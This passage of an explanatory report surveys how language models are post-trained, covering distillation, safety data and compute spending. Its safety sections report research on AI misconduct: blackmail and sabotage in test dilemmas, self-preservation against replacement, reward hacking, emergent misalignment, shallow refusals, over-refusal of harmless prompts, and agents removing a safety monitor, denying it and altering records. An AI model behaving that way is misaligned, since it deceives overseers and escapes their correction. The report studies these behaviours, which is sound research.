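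So demonstrations did reach diminishing returns, but at roughly a thousand times the number LIMA used. For a fixed number of tokens, adding prompts helped more than adding solutions to the same prompt, in line with LIMA's emphasis on diversity. Solutions with wrong final answers worked about as well as correct ones, as had been true to some extent of s1's traces and the unfiltered answers in OpenThoughts. This suggests that a model learns a good deal from a solution's method even when its answer is wrong.

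Microsoft merged its three specialists in a similar way, by fine-tuning one model on examples from all of them. Helpfulness and safety made up 33% of these examples but only 2% of the tokens, because reasoning traces are so long. A light final round of reinforcement learning improved safety and style. The team had to keep some science and coding tasks in that round, because without them the model slowly got worse at hard problems.

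### Learning from several teachers at once

Developers train specialists separately because improving one skill often damages another, and because separate teams can then work in parallel. Combining the specialists into a single model is difficult. If developers fine-tune a student model on the specialists' perfect solutions, those solutions don't show the student how to continue after making its own mistake. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) explains this weakness with a mathematical example.

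On-policy distillation gets around this by letting the student write and the teacher grade. At each token, the teacher calculates how likely it would have been to write the same thing after the same text. In the version with several teachers, the developer picks the teacher to suit the prompt, for example a mathematics specialist for the train problem. The training signal for a token y_t is

A_t = log( π_teacher(y_t) / π_student(y_t) )

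Suppose the student writes "From 9:40 to 13:05 is" and then "4". If the student gave "4" a probability of 50% and the teacher gives it only 5%, the signal is log(0.05/0.5), or −2.30, and training makes that choice less likely. If the student gave the next token 60% and the teacher gives it 90%, the signal is log(0.9/0.6), or +0.41. The student gets a signal at every token instead of one grade for the whole attempt.

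*MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes how the electronics company Xiaomi used the method on a model with 309 billion parameters. Xiaomi first fine-tuned the model on millions of examples written by its own specialised models. It then trained specialist teachers, mostly with reinforcement learning. Their tasks included 120,000 in programming, 150,000 in web search and 50,000 in general tool use. In the last stage, the fine-tuned model learned from all the teachers and from rewards for correct results, combined in one signal.

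Xiaomi says the first stage, fine-tuning, is meant to activate abilities from pretraining and give the model's answers the right format and style. LIMA describes fine-tuning in very similar terms, but Xiaomi used millions of examples to cover conversation, reasoning, coding and agent work.

On seven benchmarks, at least one teacher was better than the student had been before the last stage.

| Benchmark | Student before | Best teacher | Student after |
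|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 89.3 | 93.9 | 94.1 |
| HMMT February 2025 (mathematics) | 76.9 | 82.6 | 84.4 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 77.5 | 82.6 | 83.2 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repair) | 67.8 | 74.2 | 73.4 |
| Tau2-Bench (customer service) | 75.9 | 79.6 | 80.3 |
| Tau2-Bench, telecom tasks | 92.7 | 95.0 | 95.3 |
| BrowseComp (web search) | 42.5 | 51.7 | 45.4 |

The student caught up with its best teacher on five of these and came close on software repair, but closed only about a third of the gap on web search. Xiaomi lists five more benchmarks on which no teacher was better than the student. Most of those scores changed little, though creative writing fell from 90.1 to 86.2.

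Xiaomi and Microsoft reported different results on how far training in one area helps in others. Xiaomi found that reinforcement learning on programming tasks also improved mathematics and general reasoning. Microsoft found that mathematics and science tasks helped its software specialist, but that software tasks neither helped nor harmed mathematics and science. The companies' models and task mixtures differ too much to tell why their results differ.

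### DeepSeek's ten teachers

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that on-policy distillation replaced the stage in which DeepSeek had trained its previous model on many kinds of task together. More than ten specialist models taught the final model. To make training more stable, DeepSeek compared the final model's probabilities with its teachers' for all of the more than 100,000 possible next tokens, instead of only the token the final model had written.

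This made it more efficient to combine what the specialists had learned, but it replaced only one stage of reinforcement learning. Before that, each specialist still went through its own fine-tuning and then GRPO with tasks and rewards for its field.

Other developers have adopted similar methods. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes merging twelve specialist models into one with 250 billion parameters, and *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes merging two, one for reasoning and agent work and one for conversation and safety. According to *Counteraction-Aware Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation for General Capability Recovery with Domain Preservation* (2026), the developers of GLM-5 and Nemotron-Cascade 2 use distillation between stages to restore abilities that later training has weakened.

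A stronger teacher can make training less stable. *MOPD* (2026) merged specialist teachers into a Qwen student with 30 billion parameters. Training went smoothly when the teachers came from the same starting model as the student. It became unstable when a larger and stronger Qwen model replaced the mathematics teacher, and one version collapsed after about 18 steps. This gives developers a reason to train their own specialists even when a better model is available to copy.

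A model can also do well on the tasks it was trained on while getting worse at others. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation*, tested on-policy distillation on Qwen3-8B. The students scored 96% to 103% as high as their teachers on tests similar to the training problems, but 2% to 16% below the model they had started from on harder mathematics. Students of several teachers still lost less than models trained by reinforcement learning on the same mixtures, dropping 11.2 points on average compared with 15.7.

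Wang and colleagues used narrow training sets, such as school word problems, so a developer with hundreds of thousands of varied tasks may lose much less. In their experiments, the losses disappeared when they used both a more capable teacher and broader data. A merged model seems to keep its abilities most reliably in the areas its training prompts cover, which is a reason to use varied prompts.

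### Human comparisons nobody can count

Meta published a full count of its comparisons for Llama 2. The later reports cover tasks much more fully than human preferences, and they rarely give a total number of comparisons. The 66,000 pairs for R1's helpfulness model are an exception, but a model judged them. Microsoft trained its reward model only on human preference data bought from several vendors. It explains in detail how it turns annotators' scores of 1 to 5 into a reward, but doesn't say how many scores it bought.

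Some developers have tried to rely less on such data. For DeepSeek-V4, DeepSeek dropped the usual reward models, which give each response a single score and need a lot of human annotation. It wrote rubrics for tasks that a program can't check and had the model itself judge attempts against them. It also used reinforcement learning to improve the model's judging and reports that a minimal set of human annotations was enough. Xiaomi likewise used a language model with detailed rubrics to grade helpfulness and safety.

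These accounts can't establish that the use of human comparisons has declined across the industry. A company might buy more of them each year to check its automated judges, or buy fewer but pay experts more for each one. Without totals, outsiders can't check the common claim that developers keep collecting more human comparisons, or the opposite claim that models now make the comparisons instead.

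OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the companies behind the best-known assistants, disclose the least about their training data. They presumably also use large collections of graded tasks, but the published counts of tasks and rollouts come from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Xiaomi and Microsoft.

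## Safety behaviour and the amount of data

Most of the tests described so far measure a model's typical answer or its chance of solving a problem. Safety depends more on the model's worst answers, some of which are to requests that few people make. Training a safe assistant may therefore take more examples than training a good one.

### LIMA's thirteen safety examples

Thirteen of LIMA's thousand training prompts were toxic or malicious. Zhou and colleagues wrote responses that refused all or part of each request and explained why. They then tested the model on 30 sensitive prompts from the test set. LIMA responded safely to 80% of the 30, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent. It refused some direct requests, such as one for a celebrity's address, and was more likely to respond unsafely when a prompt only implied a harmful purpose.

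The test is too small to measure even common failures well. Six safe responses out of ten are compatible with a true safe-response rate anywhere from about 26% to 88%. If a model responds dangerously to one sensitive prompt in 10,000, a 30-prompt test has only a 0.3% chance of detecting the problem. A developer would need about 30,000 prompts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. At that failure rate, a product receiving a million sensitive prompts a day would give about 100 dangerous responses daily.

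### Llama 2 with and without safety data

Meta directly tested the effect of the amount of safety data when it developed Llama 2. It kept about 900,000 helpfulness examples fixed and trained six versions of the model with 0%, 1%, 10%, 25%, 50% and 100% of about 100,000 safety examples. It then used its two reward models to score the responses for safety and helpfulness.

As Meta added safety data, the average safety score rose substantially and the average helpfulness score stayed about the same. The very low safety scores, which came from the most unsafe responses, gradually disappeared. Meta calls safety a long-tail problem, one where the difficulty lies in a small number of very specific cases, so this matters more than the change in the average. It is good evidence that large amounts of safety data are useful. But Meta scored the responses with its own reward model, which could fail to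 detect kinds of harm that Meta's annotators had rarely labelled.

Meta's experience with demonstrations was closer to LIMA's. After a few thousand safety demonstrations, the model already wrote safe responses, often more detailed than the average annotator's. Meta then switched entirely to RLHF, using harder prompts and comparisons of the model's own responses.

It also had more than 350 people, including specialists in cybersecurity and election fraud, try to provoke unsafe responses, and it trained later versions on what they found. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the number of successful prompts per person per hour fell from 1.8 to 0.45 over several rounds. LIMA's team also found gaps in conversation and formatting only by testing for them. People keep looking for new safety gaps after release, so a developer has a reason to keep adding data.

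More safety data also led to more mistaken refusals. These stayed rare on ordinary prompts, at about 0.05% even with all the safety data. They were much more common on 210 harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as a request for a recipe for "Christmas Crack", a sweet.

### A few hundred refusals

Much smaller amounts can still make a large difference to a model that has had no safety training. *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues, 2023) added between 100 and 2,000 safety examples to 20,000 general examples from Alpaca. Their prompts came from an Anthropic collection of attempts to provoke harmful responses. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote the safe responses, most of which were refusals.

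Without the safety examples, the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA gave unsafe responses to 44 of the 50 malicious instructions the researchers checked by hand. Harmfulness scores began to fall with 100 safety examples, and 500 to 1,000 reduced them substantially. Scores on general benchmarks barely changed. The researchers found similar patterns in a larger LLaMA and in Falcon 7B, a base model from another developer.

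Adding more safety examples then made the models too cautious. The team tested them on 50 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones, such as "Where can I shoot a photo?" The model trained on 2,000 safety examples gave an exaggerated safety response to more than half of these prompts, probably because it had learned to react to words that often appear in harmful requests. Safety examples made up about 9% of its training data, close to the 10% in Meta's largest mixture, but the two teams used different tests, so their rates of mistaken refusal are not comparable.

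The wording of the safety examples mattered too. Models trained to refuse harmful questions still complied with harmful instructions more often than models whose safety examples were phrased as instructions. Even the model without safety data usually said no when asked whether it held a hateful opinion, but wrote in support of that opinion when told to. A few hundred examples can improve a model's average response to direct requests but still leave it complying with similar requests that are worded differently. Bianchi and colleagues didn't test deliberate attacks, and they expected experts to find ways around their models' refusals. They also didn't establish whether larger models need more safety examples or fewer.

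### Safety in the first few words

A small dataset can have such a large effect partly because refusals usually begin with a stock phrase. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave 330 harmful instructions to base and tuned versions of Llama-2-7B and Google's Gemma-7B. The tuned Llama began 96.1% of its responses with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

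The researchers then supplied a refusal as the first few words of the base models' responses and let the models continue.

| Base model | Harmful responses with no opening supplied | Harmful responses after "I apologize, but I cannot" |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 68.6% | 2.1% |
| Gemma-7B | 85.4% | 1.0% |

The base models had already learned from ordinary text that people who refuse a request seldom go on to fulfil it. Safety training could therefore achieve most of its effect by making the models more likely to begin with a refusal.

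To test whether it had, Qi and colleagues took a harmful answer y to each prompt x and measured how far the two versions disagreed about each token:

D_KL( π_aligned(· | x, y_<k) ‖ π_base(· | x, y_<k) )

Here y_<k is the part of the answer before token k, and D_KL is zero when both versions assign the same probabilities to the next token. The difference was much larger for the first few tokens than for later ones.

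Ordinary training does little to correct this imbalance. People who write safe demonstrations don't normally begin with harmful advice and then change their minds, so the demonstrations lack examples of recovery. In RLHF, a model that nearly always opens with a refusal is rarely penalised for what it would have written after a different opening.

These results support the claim in LIMA that alignment can work through a small change in style, but they also show why such a change may not be enough for safety. A model can refuse nearly every harmful request in a standard test while otherwise behaving much like the base model. Small amounts of later fine-tuning can also weaken safety training.

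Safety training can affect more than the start of a response. Qi and colleagues extended its effect by training on examples in which the model recovers from a bad start. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared standard DPO with training in stages. The staged method suppressed unsafe text about three times as strongly in total, and 2.7 times as strongly between tokens 20 and 100, where the effect of ordinary training has usually faded.

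Models may also recognise more harm than their responses suggest. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that a model's internal signals of harm became clearer as a harmful response went on. The signals were easy to read when the researchers inserted the markers that normally open the assistant's turn, but much weaker in the text of the response. A model can apparently recognise that a response is harmful and still continue it, so it may lack the habit of acting on that recognition.

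### Narrow training with broad effects

Training a model on one narrow subject can change how it behaves on almost any other. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on code with security flaws. The models wrote insecure code, as expected, but also gave toxic and otherwise problematic responses to general prompts. This effect, known as emergent misalignment, was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. It didn't appear when the researchers used secure code or presented the insecure code as educational. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) builds on this experiment.

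Since the educational framing removed the effect, the models seem to have learned more than a coding habit. A plausible explanation is that they learned to behave like the kind of assistant that would secretly give a user bad code. This supports the idea that a small dataset can shift behaviour widely, but it also means that a safety dataset can't be judged by itself, because data from an unrelated part of post-training might undo its effect.

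Reinforcement learning carries a similar risk, because models that learn to reward hack, or exploit a faulty grader, can become misaligned more broadly. One remedy, inoculation prompting, describes the exploit as acceptable in the training prompts. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, tried to provide the same protection in advance. They midtrained a model on data that included synthetic documents presenting reward hacking as acceptable, then trained it in environments it could exploit.

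Models trained on the documents described reward hacking favourably and approved more of their own exploits, but they still became strongly misaligned after learning to hack. A developer who only asked such a model about its beliefs could easily conclude that the training had worked. Inoculation prompting prevented the misalignment in the same setting. Jose and Stastny found that documents could predictably steer later learning when they introduced new associations, but had unpredictable effects when they had to override existing ones.

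### Demonstrations with reasons

In May 2026 Anthropic published *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026), which gives some of the most detailed before-and-after figures for safety data. The team studied fictional dilemmas in which a model could pursue its goal by committing blackmail, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of these tests. The team generated several datasets and fine-tuned the model further on each.

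| Additional training data | Tokens | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the model behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with more reasoning about ethics | About 29 million | About 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

The model acted correctly in every response in the second row, but the improvement was small. For the next two rows, the team instructed the model to think carefully about its values while it wrote the responses, then removed the instruction before training on them. In these responses, the model explained its decision instead of just ignoring the chance to misbehave.

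The advice dataset was the most efficient, although it contained ordinary conversations in which the user had the dilemma. Claude rewrote each response to fit the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution, which describes the character and values the company wants Claude to have. When the team skipped this step, the misalignment rate was 19%. This strongly supports LIMA's emphasis on quality, and the dataset was only about four times the size of LIMA's. But the model trained on it had already been through Anthropic's post-training, so the result doesn't show that 3 million tokens could make a base model safe.

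Training on similar dilemmas also did little to improve behaviour in other situations. It lowered the rate on the original tests but did not reduce misalignment on a broader automated assessment, where the model trained on advice did best overall. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on such dilemmas, and it almost never resorted to blackmail in the tests. In situations far from that training, however, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had trained with the newer methods.

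Kutasov and colleagues attribute the original failures mainly to gaps in Claude 4's safety training. Nearly all of that training consisted of chats without tools. This had been enough for earlier models that people mostly used for chat, but Claude 4 was also an agent that could send emails and take other actions. When the team added tool definitions and more varied instructions to the chat environments used for reinforcement learning, results on the dilemmas improved faster, even though the model never needed the tools. The users' requests stayed the same, so the small but significant gain came from the added variety in the environments.

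### Documents that explain the rules

The same team tried training without demonstrations, on synthetic documents about the constitution and fictional stories about AIs that behave well. A large set of these reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In a separate experiment on a smaller model, the benefits of the constitution documents lasted through reinforcement learning on harmlessness tasks.

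In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) combined documents of this kind with demonstrations, because demonstrations alone leave open what lesson the model should draw. The forum critic similarly complained that LIMA's good examples are also consistent with a harmful character. In a toy experiment, they trained two copies of Llama 3.1-8B on the same stated preferences, such as preferring cream cheese to Brie. One copy had first been trained on documents that explained these preferences by affordability, and it went on to favour cheaper things in art, transport and fashion. The other had first been trained on documents that attributed the preferences to pro-American values, and it became more pro-American on political questions.

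For a test closer to real use, the team wrote a specification, or spec, about how a model should respond to the threat of replacement. They trained Qwen models on 41 million tokens of documents about the spec, then on demonstrations from simple conversations. In the test, each model acted as a company's email agent and discovered that it might be replaced.

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B misalignment | Qwen3-32B misalignment |
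|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 68% | 54% |
| Demonstrations with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then demonstrations | 5% | 7% |

With the documents, the models needed 10 to 60 times fewer demonstrations to reach a given result. They still needed a lot of data, because the documents alone contained more than 50 times as much text as LIMA's examples. On Qwen3-32B, demonstrations with reasoning caught up when the team used enough of them, up to 80,000, but by then both methods had brought misalignment so close to zero that the test could no longer distinguish them.

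Li and colleagues also compared three specs built around the same five rules. One only stated the rules, another explained the values behind them, and a third of equal length divided them into many more detailed rules. Explanations and extra rules both reduced misalignment, but explanations did more to stop models from reinterpreting a safety rule to justify a harmful action. The Qwen2.5 model did this 20% of the time when trained on the plain rules, 12% with extra rules and 2% with explanations. For the Qwen3 model, the rates were 6%, 2% and zero.

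OpenAI had less success with a larger set of documents. Its *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, compared three models similar to o4-mini, one of the company's smaller reasoning models. Researchers trained one on 340 million tokens about AIs that choose to behave well, another on documents about AIs that behave badly, and the third on neither. All three then went through the same reasoning training.

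On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the models ranked in the expected order. In more realistic chats, the two document-trained models mostly scored about the same as each other and at least as high as the third model. The model that had read about bad behaviour even did better on a test of concern for human well-being. When the models were tested as agents, their average scores did not differ significantly.

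This is good evidence against relying on such documents alone, but it doesn't contradict Anthropic's results as much as it seems to. OpenAI deliberately left safety demonstrations and other safety training out of the experiment, and Li and colleagues had found that documents and demonstrations worked much better together than either did alone. The model that had read about well-behaved AIs also did better on a blackmail test, one of the few clear differences OpenAI found. Finally, OpenAI's documents used fictional scenarios, while Li's team wrote about a specific set of principles.

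### Principles for unfamiliar situations

Both companies now publish principles meant to cover situations that their examples don't. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude gives reasons for most of the behaviour it describes and keeps firm rules for some high-stakes cases. In October OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to exercise good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address.

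The two documents still differ in approach. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the Spec remains a set of principles and rules for action, whereas the constitution emphasises character and virtue. Mowshowitz (2026) also objects in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. Adding more easy examples wouldn't solve this, because the problem is which examples were chosen.

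Neither document shows how much training is needed to make a model follow it. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI is exploring new methods for teaching its values and plans to share results later. The company acknowledges that its models don't yet fully reflect the Spec. A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that one of its agents removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so (Constantin, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, 2026).

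Anthropic's models have also continued to behave differently in familiar tests and unfamiliar situations. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0% for misalignment on the tests that Claude 4 had failed, but Kutasov and colleagues caution that this doesn't guarantee safety elsewhere. Anthropic later searched a wider range of simulated workplaces and other settings where an agent's failure could do harm. It found agents altering records, hiding a code change and mislabelling a transcript.

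## What developers spend and why they kept scaling

Demonstrations, comparisons and rollouts have no common unit, but nearly everything a developer does in post-training uses computing time or money. Records of both suggest that post-training grew from a tiny share of some 2024 models' compute to the largest use of compute at OpenAI and Anthropic. The records contain less evidence about why developers chose to spend so much.

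### DeepSeek's GPU-hours

*DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) itemises the model's training in hours on Nvidia's H800 chips and prices each hour at $2.

| Stage | GPU-hours | Cost | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 | 95.6% |
| Extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 | 4.3% |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $10,000 | 0.2% |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5,576,000 | |

DeepSeek describes the resulting chat model as comparable to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Taken alone, the $10,000 spent on post-training it strongly supports the less-is-more thesis, but the total leaves out earlier research and test runs. The 5,000 hours also exclude the reinforcement learning used to train the R1-series model from which DeepSeek distilled V3's reasoning.

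R1's reinforcement learning took about 147,000 GPU-hours, according to Lambert, or $294,000 at the same price. That is 29 times as many GPU-hours as V3's post-training, and about 5% of the combined compute for R1 and its base model. InstructGPT's share was 1.8%, so the share doesn't follow a steady trend across the three models.

Such totals can hide repeated runs and testing. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, describes about nine days of post-training. The team ran each stage several times to find good settings, because the theory of reinforcement learning gives little guidance on choosing them. Testing intermediate versions also took a larger share of compute than in pretraining, since reasoning models write long answers. Pretraining still used most of the roughly 1.4 million GPU-hours implied by the report's total of $2.75 million at $2 an hour.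 For the later Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, Lambert reports a reinforcement learning stage of four weeks on 200 GPUs, which is about 134,000 GPU-hours, or roughly a tenth of the earlier total.

Larger developers run many more experiments. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, found that final training runs make up a small share of research and development compute at OpenAI and at the Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax. The GPU-hours used to train one finished model may therefore be a poor guide to what its developer spent on learning how to train it.

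### An estimate for OpenAI and Anthropic

SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, has estimated how OpenAI and Anthropic together divide all their compute. Lambert (2026) reproduces the firm's chart, taken from the news site OfficeChai, in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, a talk at Cornell University.

| Use of compute | First quarter of 2024 | Fourth quarter of 2026 |
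|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 67% | 7% |
| Post-training, including reinforcement learning | 5% | 55% |
| Everything else, including serving users | 28% | 38% |

By these figures, post-training's share of training compute rose from 7% to 89%. The figures are an outside firm's estimates, not the companies' accounts. They cover all compute, whereas DeepSeek's figures cover only the finished models, so the two sets of percentages can't be treated as one trend.

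Epoch AI calculates from reported figures that OpenAI split its compute about equally between R&D and serving users in 2025, and that R&D's share was higher in 2024. This is consistent with the growth in the bottom row, but we can't use it to check how the estimate divides training between the other two rows.

The timing is also plausible. In June 2025, SemiAnalysis wrote that developers were still generally spending little on reinforcement learning, especially compared with pretraining. Lambert (2026) says in *My recent talks on the state of post-training & open models* that post-training went from a fairly lightweight process to the main means of frontier progress in 18 months. If both are right, most of the shift has happened since mid-2025.

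The companies can do more pretraining even as its share falls. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing capacity grew from the equivalent of 103,000 Nvidia H100 chips in 2023 to 1.7 million in 2025. Two thirds of the first figure is about 69,000 chips, and 7% of the second is about 119,000. This comparison is rough, because it applies percentages for two companies to OpenAI alone and ignores OpenAI's growth in 2026, but it shows that pretraining could grow even after losing nine tenths of its share.

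### Longer attempts

Part of the growth comes from the rising cost of each rollout. Lambert's talk includes a chart of a million rollouts that Microsoft AI recorded in one day of a production run.

| Kind of task | Median time per rollout | Turns |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 2 minutes | 1 |
| Mathematics and science | 7 minutes | 1 |
| Tool use | 12 minutes | 13 |
| Competitive programming | 34 minutes | 1 |
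| Web research | 51 minutes | 89 |
| Web development | 58 minutes | 104 |
| Software engineering | 93 minutes | 249 |

A software rollout takes 13 times as long as a mathematics rollout, but a pass-or-fail grade gives the model no more information about the longer one. Long rollouts also need more memory. When a program can't check the work, developers pay to run a language model as the grader. Lambert cites an OpenAI estimate from August 2026 that monitoring models' reasoning adds about 20% to the compute of the runs it covers. A developer could therefore use several times as much post-training compute without giving the model more tasks to learn from.

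### What data and environments cost

Public figures for data spending come mostly from analysts and sellers. *SemiAnalysis最新对谈*, a July 2026 article by 许 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, reports that SemiAnalysis's analysts expect the major AI companies' data budgets to pass $10 billion in 2026. They estimate that a single high-quality software engineering task for reinforcement learning costs more than $10,000.

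*本周AI项目推荐* (黄, 2026), a survey of Chinese data start-ups, puts spending on human data at several leading AI companies at nearly $1 billion a year, but doesn't make clear whether that figure is per company or combined. The estimate comes from Handshake, which sells such data and benefits if customers think their rivals buy a lot of it. The article also gives much lower figures for ByteDance, which reportedly budgeted tens of millions of yuan (several million dollars) for data to train world models in 2026, and less than that for coding data.

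Compute costs far more than data. In *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You of Epoch AI puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023. If post-training took 55% of that, it would cost Anthropic about $5.5 billion a quarter, more than half of what SemiAnalysis expects all the major companies to spend on data in a year. Both the 55% and the data forecast come from SemiAnalysis, so the comparison relies heavily on one firm's judgment.

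### From 90,000 pull requests to 2,294 tasks

The difficulty of building tasks helps explain why one can cost $10,000. In *There is no posttraining data commons*, an essay for the open-model group Open Athena, Hall (2026) observes that pretraining uses documents, which people had already written and put online, while reinforcement learning uses tasks. A model must be able to return to the same starting point after each attempt, and most human work leaves no record that would allow this. For example, after an accountant completes a client's tax return, the finished form survives, but the client's confused emails and missing receipts don't, so a model can't attempt the same job from the beginning.

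Software is the main exception, because programmers routinely save old versions of their code, describe faults in writing and write tests. Even so, most of their records can't become tasks. SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software repairs, started with more than 90,000 pull requests from 12 Python projects. Only 11,407 had been accepted, had a linked description of the problem and changed a test. About 80% of these failed for other reasons, for example because the old version of the software couldn't be rebuilt, which left 2,294 tasks.

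Many of the tasks in SWE-bench turned out to be faulty. OpenAI hired 93 experienced Python developers to review 1,699 of them, and the reviewers flagged more than two thirds for vague instructions, unfair tests or other serious problems. OpenAI kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. A later audit found that about a sixth of those 500 were also broken. If the same rates applied to all 2,294 tasks, about 560 would be sound, or roughly one for every 160 pull requests originally collected.

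Microsoft built 265,617 software tasks from 102 million pull requests, or about one task for every 380 requests. At $10,000 each, that many tasks would cost $2.7 billion, which helps explain why Microsoft had AI agents do much of the construction. Hall likens turning software projects into tasks to manufacturing rather than curation, since some of the information a task needs may never have been written down. LIMA's method depends on having a large supply of examples from which to choose the best.

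### Better models from the same pretraining

The most direct explanation for the spending is that post-training gives models capabilities their developers want, as well as a better style. According to SemiAnalysis, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, so 18 months of improvement came from post-training alone.

Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) discusses pretraining loss, which measures how well a base model predicts text and isn't affected by later training. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that reinforcement learning teaches models skills such as solving science problems and writing code. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index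 of capability tests. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better pretraining result than o3 but scored 137, against 149 for o3. The companies measure loss on different data, and the index combines results from different test settings, so small gaps mean little. Within the Claude series, though, a ten-point gain with almost no change in loss is good evidence that something after pretraining mattered.

OLMoE, another model from the Allen Institute for AI, is a smaller and more open example. Lambert reports that its average score on popular benchmarks rose from 35 to 48 between two versions, although the institute left most of the pretraining unchanged.

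The timing of faster progress is weaker evidence for the same conclusion. In a November 2026 entry in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running page of short posts, nostalgebraist (2024) argues that OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, and Anthropic's in late 2025. The author suggests that each company sped up when it began large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning. Others attribute Anthropic's acceleration to coding agents that help its researchers, and the two explanations are hard to separate with so few models.

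This explanation would be weaker if base models could match the tuned ones with better prompts and sampling, as critics found for several papers on small Qwen models, or if the gains disappeared on new tasks. Pretraining also still matters. SemiAnalysis says that Anthropic, xAI and especially Google gained significantly from scaling it up.

### A cheap place to expand

Developers also had to choose between post-training and other uses of the same chips. Epoch AI believes OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 partly because post-training offered better returns on additional compute. OpenAI also couldn't expand post-training fast enough to use as much compute as GPT-4.5 had.

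R1 shows why scaling reinforcement learning might have brought better returns than scaling pretraining. Ten times as much reinforcement learning would have raised the combined compute of R1 and its base model by about 45%, while doubling the pretraining would have raised it by about 91%. A developer could therefore test a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning with about half as much extra compute as it would take to double pretraining.

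That advantage shrinks as post-training grows. If post-training already takes 55% of a company's compute, scaling it up another tenfold would require almost six times as much compute in total. Developers who kept scaling at that point would need a stronger reason than that post-training started out using little compute.

### Filling many small gaps

Developers may also want their models to handle many languages, tools and unusual requests. If a commercial assistant had 5,000 weaknesses like LIMA's in conversation, and fixing each took 30 examples, its developer would need 150,000 examples.

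The services data companies now sell suggest that developers do look for this breadth. One start-up that 黄 describes recruits doctors, lawyers, tax specialists and insurance staff as well as programmers. Its finance experts design a realistic research task, gather company filings and market data, set the standard for an acceptable answer, and check the model's conclusions for misread figures and missing risks. UniPat AI, a research group, worked with experts and used language models to build more than 4,700 scientific tasks in over 50 disciplines, then used the tasks to improve a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model. This dataset is far larger than LIMA's thousand examples but averages fewer than a hundred tasks per discipline, so it supports the case for both wide coverage and small datasets within each field.

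Developers would need to cover fewer kinds of tasks if training on one kind improved many others, but Xiaomi and Microsoft reported different results on whether it does. Meta removed 95% of Behemoth's fine-tuning examples as too easy, which suggests that developers sometimes collect examples to fix weaknesses their model no longer has.

### Small gains and many users

Zhou and colleagues graded 50 LIMA responses and found that six failed to meet the prompt's requirements. At that rate, a million requests would produce 120,000 failures. Because the sample is small, the true number could plausibly be between about 45,000 and 243,000.

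A test with 300 prompts would nearly always miss a drop in the failure rate from 12% to 11%. A researcher would need to grade about 16,000 responses from each version of the model to have an 80% chance of detecting it. But OpenAI serves around a billion people, according to Epoch AI, and if each made one request a day, the drop would prevent ten million failures daily. A $500,000 contract for preference data would cost a twentieth of a cent per user.

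Power laws fitted to small models suggest that each further gain takes more data than the last, but a company with that many users can keep paying for data long after a research group would stop. This argument rests mostly on arithmetic, because Meta, for one, didn't report how much its later comparisons helped users. If users couldn't tell the versions apart in blind tests, or were no more likely to stay with the better one, small gains wouldn't explain the spending well.

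### Cheap examples and expensive tasks

Models can now write and grade examples very cheaply. In the budget experiments by Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter, a synthetic comparison cost $0.0011. At that price, the $10,000 a developer might pay for one software task would buy about nine million comparisons.

Low prices help explain the 25 million synthetic examples used for Llama 3.1 and the small human share in Nemotron-4's data, but not why developers also buy tasks at five-figure prices. Cost was probably not the main reason for scaling. If it were, developers should have bought less expert work as synthetic data improved, but SemiAnalysis's estimate of a $10 billion data market suggests that they bought more of both.

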